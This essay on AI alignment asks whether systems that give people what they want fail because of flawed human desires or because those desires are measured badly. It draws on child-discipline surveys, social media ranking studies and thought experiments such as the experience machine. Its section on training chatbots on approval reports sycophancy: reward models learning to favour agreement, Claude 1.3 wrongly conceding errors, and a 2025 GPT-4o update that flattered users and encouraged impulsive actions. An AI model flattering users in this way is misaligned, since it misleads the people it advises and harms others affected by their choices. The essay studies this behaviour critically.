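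Kateman calls his alternative, an AI that serves all sentient beings, "sentient alignment". He agrees with the philosopher Peter Singer that a benevolent superintelligent AI could improve the world even if humans did not control it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where BrianK posted the article, objected that nobody can ensure that an AI is compassionate to animals before they can ensure anything about how it behaves. Many opponents of cruelty would also dislike some of the possible results. Kateman says such an AI might ban animal testing and close zoos, but might also destroy nonessential ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

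### Harmful views held by large numbers

Kateman's critics can point out that many people don't think eating meat harms anyone. Kazeev and Phan argue that very large numbers of people also hold values that harm other humans. One of their main examples is the physical punishment of children. They write that about 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

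The first figure comes from UNICEF's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2014), which gives an average of about four in five for 62 countries or areas, most of them with low or middle incomes, and counts shouting at a child as violent discipline. About six in ten children had experienced physical punishment in the previous month, and about 17 per cent had experienced its most severe forms, such as blows to the head or hard, repeated beating. The current estimate in UNICEF's *Violent discipline*, updated in June 2026, is that two in three children regularly experience violent punishment at home. That is 1.6 billion children, of whom about 1.2 billion experience physical punishment. The lower proportion does not prove that parents have become gentler, because the surveys' age ranges and respondents have changed.

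The second figure is better supported. UN News' *Evidence on rampant violence against children 'compels us to act'* reported in 2014 that about a third of adults considered physical punishment necessary. UNICEF's *Nearly 400 million young children worldwide regularly experience violent discipline at home* (2024) puts the share at slightly more than one in four mothers and primary caregivers, using data from 93 countries that are home to about half of the world's women aged 15 to 49. Although this is a minority, it is still a very large number of people. An earlier UNICEF study counted 1.1 billion caregivers who thought physical punishment necessary, according to Nation's *Most children exposed to violence as form of discipline*.

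Together, the two figures suggest that many people hit children without believing they need to. In the 2014 data, most adults considered physical punishment necessary in only four of 59 countries: Liberia, Nigeria, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Vanuatu. In every country except Swaziland, the share of children who experienced it was higher than the share of adults who thought it necessary. Part of the gap may arise because the adult surveyed was not the one who hit the child. But a later UNICEF release on Europe and Central Asia reported the same pattern among parents. More than 90 per cent thought physical punishment and psychological aggression were unnecessary, but many used them anyway, often because they could not control their emotions.

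Plato's thesis is a good description of the parents who think physical punishment is necessary. They want to bring up a decent child, but they have chosen a means that UNICEF says is ineffective and harmful. Research in Viet Nam that UNICEF cites found that many fathers and grandfathers thought physical punishment should be planned, not an outburst of temper. Education may change such views. In Yemen, 51 per cent of mothers and primary caregivers with no schooling considered physical punishment necessary, against 21 per cent of those with secondary education or more, although the second group is probably also richer. Parents who hit in anger are more like Stocker's politician, because they already know about the harm, as he does, but knowing is not enough to stop them.

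Kazeev and Phan also mention the acceptance of wife-beating. UNICEF found that, across 102 countries, 44 per cent of girls aged 15 to 19 thought a husband was justified in hitting his wife in at least one of five situations. They most often accepted neglecting the children as a reason (32 per cent), and half as many accepted burning the food (16 per cent). In 28 of the 60 countries with data on both sexes, girls were more likely than boys to think a husband was justified.

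A girl can think that a husband is entitled to hit his wife and still hope that hers never does, so these girls were not telling the interviewers what they wanted. UNICEF adds that women whose partners have hit them are more likely to call it justified, perhaps because this helps them to cope. Their agreement may therefore result from the violence, and it would be perverse to use it as a reason to allow more. But the answers show that the belief is common among the people it endangers, so a critic cannot always rely on the victims to object.

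Some harmful views concern conduct that barely affects anyone else. Kazeev and Phan report that majorities across much of the Middle East, Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality, and that consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. They estimate that the countries with such majorities have well over two billion adults, but their wording suggests that they added up whole national populations, which would include people who disagree with the majority. Gabriel warns that counting preferences about how other people live, including other people's sexuality, can take away those people's freedom.

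Few of the people in these surveys seem to want harm for its own sake. Most of those who defend a harmful practice think it is right. Plato would have predicted this, but it is not reassuring, because people who believe they are doing right may have less reason to stop.

### Harmless in one person, harmful in everyone

Other desires do no damage until many people act on them. Immanuel Kant mocked the idea that people would live in harmony if they all wanted the same thing. He recalled a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France to want whatever his brother Charles wanted. Both men wanted Milan, so their shared desire brought them into conflict.

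Arms races work in a similar way. Suppose two countries each want to be safe. One spends *a* on weapons and the other spends *b*. The value of the result to the first country is 10(*a* − *b*) − *a*², where 10(*a* − *b*) is its military advantage and *a*² is the cost of its weapons. The other country's value has the same form, with *a* and *b* exchanged. The first country does best by spending 5, whatever *b* is. The table shows the value to it of spending nothing or 5.

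| | Rival spends 0 | Rival spends 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Spends 5 | 25 | −25 |

Both countries therefore spend 5 and end up at −25, when they could have stayed at 0. Neither has made a mistake. If each told a competent AI system to do as well as possible for its own country, whatever the other did, the two systems would produce the same result, perhaps faster.

Whether this counts against the desires depends on what the countries want. If they want to be safe, a treaty that both could check would give each of them what it wants, so the problem is the lack of an agreement. If each wants to be stronger than the other, no treaty can satisfy both, because one country's lead is always the other's shortfall.

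In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey players, who at the time mostly played without helmets but would have welcomed an agreement to wear them. One player told a reporter that going without was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Someone who watched the players would have concluded that they preferred to play without them.

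People who want status are harder to help. Solnick and Hemenway, in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half preferred the world in which they were poorer but ahead. One person who wants to be ahead does little harm. If everyone wants it, a system that makes them all richer will still leave most of them disappointed.

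Kazeev and Phan's figures on corruption are partly relevant here. In Lebanon, 54 per cent of citizens had used *wasta*, or personal connections, to get public services. Each of them may only have wanted a permit or a doctor's appointment. But when most people use connections, those who have none wait longer, which gives them a stronger reason to find some. Kazeev and Phan describe this as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, not a defect of character. Some of their other figures, such as the 68 per cent of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, are weaker evidence of what people value. Someone could agree with that statement and detest corruption because of it.

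### Harsanyi's exclusion

A society or machine that is meant to give people what they want needs a rule for desires whose satisfaction harms others. The obvious rule is to add up the strength of the desires on each side, which often protects the victims but fails when enough people have the harmful desire. For example, if a prisoner's desire not to be tortured has a strength of 5,000, and 10,000 spectators each have a desire of strength 1 to watch him suffer, their desires outweigh his by two to one.

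The economist John Harsanyi, who believed that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, avoided this result in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) by excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This rules out the spectators' desires, so only the prisoner's count.

Critics object that excluding antisocial desires means judging desires by a standard other than desire. Harsanyi holds that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. But a sadist's want may be as strong and as well informed as anyone else's. Excluding it for being antisocial implies that some desires are bad regardless of what the people who have them think, as defenders of the flawed-desire view claim.

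Harsanyi's answer was that the reason to care about other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. He still counts the sadist as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of the sadist's personality. This is a good reason for the exclusion, and it shows that Harsanyi did not add it merely to avoid an embarrassing example. But it does not answer the objection, because it makes goodwill the standard for judging the sadist's desires whether or not he feels any goodwill himself.

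A more neutral rule would leave out every preference about what happens to other people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these "external" preferences and objected to counting them alongside people's preferences about their own lives. The rule would leave out the spectators' preferences without anyone having to call them malicious, but it would also leave out a mother's wish for her daughter to recover from an illness and the wishes of the Californians who voted for bigger cages. A critic who wants to count these but not the spectators' has to say that some external preferences are better than others.

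Harsanyi's exclusion also doesn't cover desires that harm others through indifference. A shopper who wants cheap eggs is neither sadistic nor envious, so the desire still counts. The hens are protected only if their own aversion to being caged counts too, and many people who would readily exclude sadistic desires would not count that aversion.

Desires for status are even harder to judge, because Harsanyi's list includes envy. The people at Harvard who chose to be poorer but ahead may have been envious, or may have wanted the respect that a high income brings. Wanting to win a race, or any other competition, means wanting the other competitors to lose, and it would be absurd to treat that as malice. Someone has to decide which of these desires are harmless, and the strength of a desire doesn't show whether it is.

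## What recommender systems and chatbots show about what people want

Anyone who tries to give people what they want has to decide which desires to count, and social media companies mostly count the ones people act on. A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. It typically predicts which ones the person will click on, reply to or keep watching, and puts those first. Developers similarly train chatbots partly on answers that people rate highly.

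Recommender systems and chatbots optimise for the choices of millions of people, so they test the two views better than any single wish could. On the faulty-execution view, clicks and ratings are poor proxies for what people want, whereas on the flawed-desire view they reflect a real desire that the systems are satisfying.

### One user, two selves

Many people regret the time they spend online. This may be because platforms make their money from advertising and have little reason to care whether users are happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that it could also happen on a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it to be kind. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have wanted someone to take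 the bowl away.

In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If a post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self gets a chance to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
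- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to read a post.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it wants to leave, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each one wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

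- average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average benefit of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The user stays away if the benefit would be negative. Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 2, so an interesting post is worth twice what the user would otherwise be doing.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
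| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell whether they grew from five posts to eight because its content got better or because it got harder to stop looking at. In the second case, if the company keeps going, visits will grow to ten posts, and then the user will abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with no benefit at all. The same can happen when the more moreish posts are also somewhat better, although a little moreishness may then do the user good. Their result still allows popular things to be good for people, and a host who refills an empty salad bowl, for example, is probably right to do so.

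The model shows how a well-meaning optimiser could harm people by assuming that their behaviour reveals what they want. But it assumes the faulty-execution view, so it cannot be evidence for it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, though they admit that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. The impulsive self also gets something out of the posts, which the model doesn't count as a benefit. A defender of the flawed-desire view could keep the equations and say that *p* measures one of the user's own appetites. Further progress requires asking real users what they think of the posts that hold their attention.

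### What Twitter's users said about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter (now X) ranked highest for 806 American users in February 2023 with what those users said they wanted to see. The ranking relied on predictions of behaviour, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed together in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

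The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the recent ones (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants' choice of whom to follow does not explain these differences, because the recent tweets reflected the same choice.

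Participants wanted the selected tweets very slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the selected *political* tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking seems to have kept people reading political tweets that they would rather not have seen. That supports the faulty-execution view, since Twitter could have got a more accurate measure of what people wanted simply by asking them.

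Milli and colleagues then used the answers to pick, from the twenty or so tweets that each participant had read, the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's selection, and they made people happier. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, and almost all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

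This cost is better evidence for the flawed-desire view than the angry tweets themselves. A bad proxy cannot explain it, because the researchers gave people what they said they wanted, which was to be spared abuse while their opponents went on receiving it. The researchers also tried choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a participant wanted two tweets equally. That greatly reduced the hostility without filling the selection with tweets from the reader's own side, but it relied on a standard that no participant had asked for.

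The evidence has limits. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of those for engagement, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their opponents.

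### When a reply is an objection

Some of what platforms count as engagement is closer to people objecting to what they see. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. But among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote values slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

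The users' own behaviour suggests a reason. The posts they liked or reposted tended to match their values, with a correlation for likes of 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans. For replies, the correlations were close to zero (−0.07 and 0.06). People often reply to a post because they object to it. Epstein and colleagues note that X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who often reply to posts they object to may be shown more such posts.

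If that is what happens, it is a clear case of faulty execution. Somebody who answers a post with "This is disgraceful" has not asked for more posts like it. Some people do enjoy arguing and come back for more, and for them the ranking is working well. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replying changes what X shows.

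### Paying to be rid of something one uses

People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would like to see less anger or that they value caring for others, so their answers may show only how they like to think of themselves. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which money was at stake. Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. It was in the students' interest to answer truthfully, because the researchers would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied that they would accept it.

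They also asked what a student would pay, or want to receive, if all the participants at their university deactivated their accounts together. The averages for current users appear in the researchers' own later account, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | would want $55 | would want $47 |
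| The student leaves, and the researchers ask the others to leave too | would want $39 | would want $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The last row suggests that TikTok's users would on average be better off without it, though an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that it does them a lot of good. Sixty per cent of TikTok's users and 46 per cent of Instagram's put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Only 5 per cent of the students said they would prefer a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison, so they were not simply hostile to apps.

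The researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted switched off. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users gave as their main reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

A student in this position can reasonably want to be on Instagram while her friends are, and also want none of them to be. Unlike the guest with the crisps, she doesn't have to feel conflicted, and neither desire is bad. The hockey players who went without helmets were in the same position. Her choice to use Instagram reflects a genuine preference about whether to join a platform that everyone else uses, but not about whether the platform should exist. The result therefore supports the faulty-execution view, although she needs an agreement with other people rather than better wording.

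When asked directly, however, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60 per cent who valued it negatively in the experiment. People evidently find it easier to want a month's break alongside others than to want the platform abolished, so a stated desire can depend a good deal on the question. The students who would pay to have everyone leave are also expressing what Dworkin calls an external preference, which is a preference about how other people live. A large minority of TikTok's users did not want it gone, and their wishes count too. College students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing online.

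### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbot developers start with a model trained on a huge amount of text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. Then they ask people which of several answers to the same question they prefer. They use these choices to train a preference model to predict which answer a person would choose. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people choose the answer that agrees with them a little more often than they should, the preference model will learn to give agreement higher scores, and the chatbot will learn to agree, even if nobody asked for flattery.

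Researchers call this habit sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots that are now long out of date. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and being truthful also improved those chances.

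Another test in that study favours the faulty-execution view. Sharma and colleagues gave the preference model behind Claude 2 conversations in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The answers it scored highest were more truthful than those it scored highest without the request. So the preference model contained some information about which answers were true that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

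The same problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

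OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI presents the episode as faulty execution: its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but it used a signal that rewarded it. This explanation is convenient for a company that would rather not criticise its customers' tastes, and the favourable trial casts doubt on it. If people liked the flattering version, the thumbs-up button measured their taste quite well. But the update also changed how ChatGPT remembered past conversations and used recent information. The users in the trial may have liked those changes and put up with the flattery,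 and OpenAI's account includes no figures that would separate the two effects.

### How strong is the appetite for flattery?

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery by changing only how agreeable the chatbot is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to take steps to repair it than people whose AI flattered less. But they rated the AI's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing to repair it.

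A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would learn what people had enjoyed but be misled about what had helped them. The harm also falls partly on the other person in the quarrel, who never rated anything. Both points favour the flawed-desire view. But the experiment doesn't show whether people knew they were being flattered. Most people who ask for advice want good advice, and if they mistook flattery for it, they were deceived, like the man who put salt in his coffee. A fairer test of whether they wanted flattery would be to label the chatbot "agrees with everyone" and see who still preferred it.

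Kazeev and Phan think people have a strong appetite for agreement. They write that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. They add that raters who can't judge an answer for themselves go by how fluent, confident and long it is. This second point counts against their view, because a rater who mistakes a confident answer for a correct one wanted the correct one.

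The most detailed evidence so far suggests that people want chatbots to side with them less than Kazeev and Phan describe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers imagined that they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared answers for a project on differences in values. An AI grader, which agreed with human judges about 92 per cent of the time, scored how far each answer sided with the user.

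| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was modest in two collections and almost absent in the third. It was often largest when the user was right, for example about a factual claim. There is nothing wrong with wanting a chatbot to confirm something true.

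The exception was when people were wrong about a moral question or their dealings with others. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 percentage points in these cases. In HH-RLHF it was only 3.4, and in Community Alignment people preferred the *less* agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people's role in each project may matter. A member of the public picks the answer they like, whereas someone comparing answers for a study of values may think more about what a good answer would be. If so, the same person might reward flattery in the first role and mark it down in the second. This explanation is still a guess, because the collections also differ in who took part and what they asked.

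Some sycophancy has little to do with whether people like it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, which develops chatbots, found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question made 14 models agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. The users were fictional, so no real person had rewarded the change.

They also trained a small model using another AI model as the grader. They chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness, and wrote grading criteria that either emphasised or played down each one. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with playing them down, while emphasising values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Wanting a supportive assistant is reasonable, so the fault here lies in how that desire was turned into grading criteria.

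### When words are better than deeds

Correcting what people say they want by watching what they do often makes things worse on social media, although stories about wishes make it look sensible. In those stories the stated desire is usually crude and the unstated one is good, as when Midas asked for gold but reached for bread. In the following cases from social media and chatbots, the stated desire is the better one. Twitter's users said they did not want the political tweets that held their attention, and X's users argued with posts that offended their values. Kazeev and Phan add that people say honesty is among the qualities they most value in an AI, while the feedback they give in conversation rewards the opposite.

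There are good reasons why this might happen. Someone who answers the question "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" is deciding whether to see such tweets regularly, and a year of angry tweets matters even if each one is a small thing. Someone who stops to read one is thinking only about that tweet. People can also say they want something that no individual choice could bring about, such as a campus where nobody uses Instagram. A less flattering reason is that people know which answer sounds better. The payments that Bursztyn and colleagues used reduce this worry for TikTok and Instagram, but it remains for chatbots, because it is much easier to say that you want an honest assistant than to thank it for telling you that you were wrong.

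On the faulty-execution reading, a person's considered answer is what they want, and clicks are a bad measure of it. Goodhart's law then explains why the results got worse as platforms became better at producing clicks. On the flawed-desire reading, clicks also reveal a desire, which people still have even if they disapprove of it. Both readings support much the same repair, which is to give more weight to what people say. They would lead to different conclusions if people kept returning to the old version after trying the repaired one. A defender of the faulty-execution view would have to call that another failure of measurement, which would again make the view close to true by definition.

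Both readings also assume that the desire existed before the system found it, which Kanwal and Tran (2026) dispute in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and change over time, and that people partly form them by acting and by using technology. In one of their examples, a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain.

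If a platform created the appetite it now satisfies, the result is weaker evidence of what people wanted than of what the platform can make them want. People must have been susceptible to this influence in the first place, but a susceptibility is not yet a desire. Kanwal and Tran's argument gives at least as much reason to doubt stated desires. People judge a medical treatment differently depending on whether a question mentions the chance of surviving or the chance of dying, so a survey may help to create the opinion it records.

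To find out whether the appetite came before the systems, researchers would need to know what people wanted before they used them. The audits of Twitter and X studied people who were already regular users, whose timelines may have been shaping their tastes for years.

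## Ideals carried out in full: utopias, immortality and the experience machine

A study of a real platform always leaves some doubt about whether the system gave people what they wanted. Philosophers and novelists can remove that doubt by supposing that a wish comes true in full, then asking whether the result is good. If it is bad, the fault must lie either in the desire or in how somebody described it.

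### Living for ever

Many people would like never to die. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that they would find endless life unbearable. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. In Williams's telling, she is 342 and has stayed 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

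According to *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams argues that death is, other things being equal, bad for the person who dies, and that immortality would be intolerable. He bases the first claim on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A woman's desire to finish her novel is one example, and death would frustrate it. A desire for dinner tonight may be different, because someone may want dinner only on the assumption that they will still be alive.

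His case against immortality is a dilemma:

1. An immortal person's character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
2. If it stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could interest someone like her, and she will be bored.
3. If it changes enough to keep supplying new interests, her later life will have too little to do with the aims that made her want to go on living.
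4. Either way, she does not get what she hoped for.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, attacks the second premise in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Some pleasures are exhausted once enjoyed, so someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may have no wish to climb it again. Others, such as music, good food, sex and prayer, are repeatable, because the appetite for them returns after a while. Fischer sees no reason why a life with a varied mix of these should become tedious. He also accuses Williams of setting a higher standard for immortal lives than for mortal ones, which contain plenty of boredom and change and are still worth living.

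Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids this last objection, but finds that even the best version of the argument supports only a weaker conclusion: some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

Wishing for immortality would be much safer for someone who could withdraw the wish. A person who asks to live "for as long as I want to" escapes the tedium and gives up almost nothing she cared about. She has a reason to want more time while she has categorical desires, and she can stop when they run out, so she never needs to want eternity. On this reading, the wish for immortality is like Midas's wish, reasonable but with no way to stop what it grants.

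Čapek's play suggests that the switch might not be enough. Elina has one, since she can let the elixir wear off, but she spends much of the play trying to recover the recipe because she is afraid to die. If a person can go on wanting to live after losing every reason to, following the longer wording will keep her alive and bored. Her fear would then be at fault, much like a craving that outlasts the pleasure.

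### A machine that supplies any experience

People often say they just want to be happy. The American philosopher Robert Nozick tested this in 1974 by imagining a machine that grants the wish. In the version from his 1989 book, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine offers any experiences a person might desire, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. Users will not remember plugging in, and everyone else has the same option, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. The question is whether you would enter it for life.

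Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and they do. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students chose reality when asked a version of the question. Nozick inferred that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. If so, "I just want to be happy" is a careless description of a better desire, as the faulty-execution view predicts.

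The inference holds only if there is no better explanation of the refusals. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard proposed status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He reversed the story, so that people imagined they were already in the machine by mistake. An official tells them, "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (as quoted in *A Response to Experience Machine*, 2022). They can return to their real life, or stay and have the conversation erased from memory.

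De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different information about life outside the experience machine. He also tried a version that emphasised how unfamiliar that life would be.

| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| No description | 46% |
| "Not at all like" their life so far | 59% |

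If people cared greatly about reality, more of them should have chosen to leave the machine, especially when their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that it is wrong to treat the usual reaction to Nozick's story as evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy exaggerates status quo bias when it uses the bias to explain why only 13 per cent would leave the machine while a large majority refuse to enter it. The 13 per cent comes from a version in which leaving meant going to prison, which three of 24 students chose. The Monaco result is better evidence, though it differs by one student from the result of the version that doesn't describe life outside the machine.

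Another explanation is that people reasonably don't want to lose everyone they know by leaving the machine. Weijers tested this on American adults in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Of 140 people offered a place in a machine, 42 per cent thought that accepting would be best for them. Of another 101 people, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent would accept. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers argues that people care less about reality than about continuing their relationships, even if the machine only simulates them.

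Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that earlier surveys did not separate preferences about reality from preferences about pleasure. In one of Weijers's versions, participants chose for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine where life was much more enjoyable, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine for him. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

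The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A harder problem is that participants in Rowland's version give up nothing by choosing the real life, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. His result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight but does not show how much. Weijers's results suggest that many would give it up for enough pleasure or company.

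The faulty-execution view therefore has a reasonable case. For most people, "I just want to be happy" seems to be short for a desire that includes real friends and real achievements. For the minority who would gladly plug into the experience machine, it may describe exactly what they want, and a critic who thinks they are making a mistake has to appeal to something other than their desires.

People inside Nozick's experience machine do not know they are in it, so they would not complain about it. Their contentment is as weak a sign of success as the silence of a user who cannot reach the regret button. De Brigard's reversal avoids this problem by telling people they are in the machine before asking whether they would stay. But it cannot show whether those who would stay are attached to something good or merely used to it.

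De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites real-life evidence that some users of the online world Second Life find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Unlike users of Nozick's machine, though, they have the advantages of knowing that their world is virtual and of meeting other people in it.

### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, imagines that technology has developed as far as it can and that politics has gone well too. Machines do every job better than people, and anyone can alter their body or mind at will. He asks what people in this "solved world" would have left to do.

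Losing paid work is the smaller difficulty, since children and retired people already live without it. Many leisure activities are partly means to an end as well. People go running to keep fit, but in a solved world a pill would keep them fit. A parent who enjoys putting a child to bed would know that a robot could do it more skilfully.

Someone who drives to the cinema only to see a film loses nothing if they can see it without the drive. But people often want to be the one who brings about a good result, and a perfect optimiser frustrates that desire by achieving the result without them. A doctor who wants her patients to be well should be delighted when nobody is ill any more. If she also wants to be needed, that desire can be satisfied only while someone is suffering. She is not malicious, and she may never have noticed that she wanted both, but specifying her desire to be needed in more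 detail would not remove its dependence on other people's troubles.

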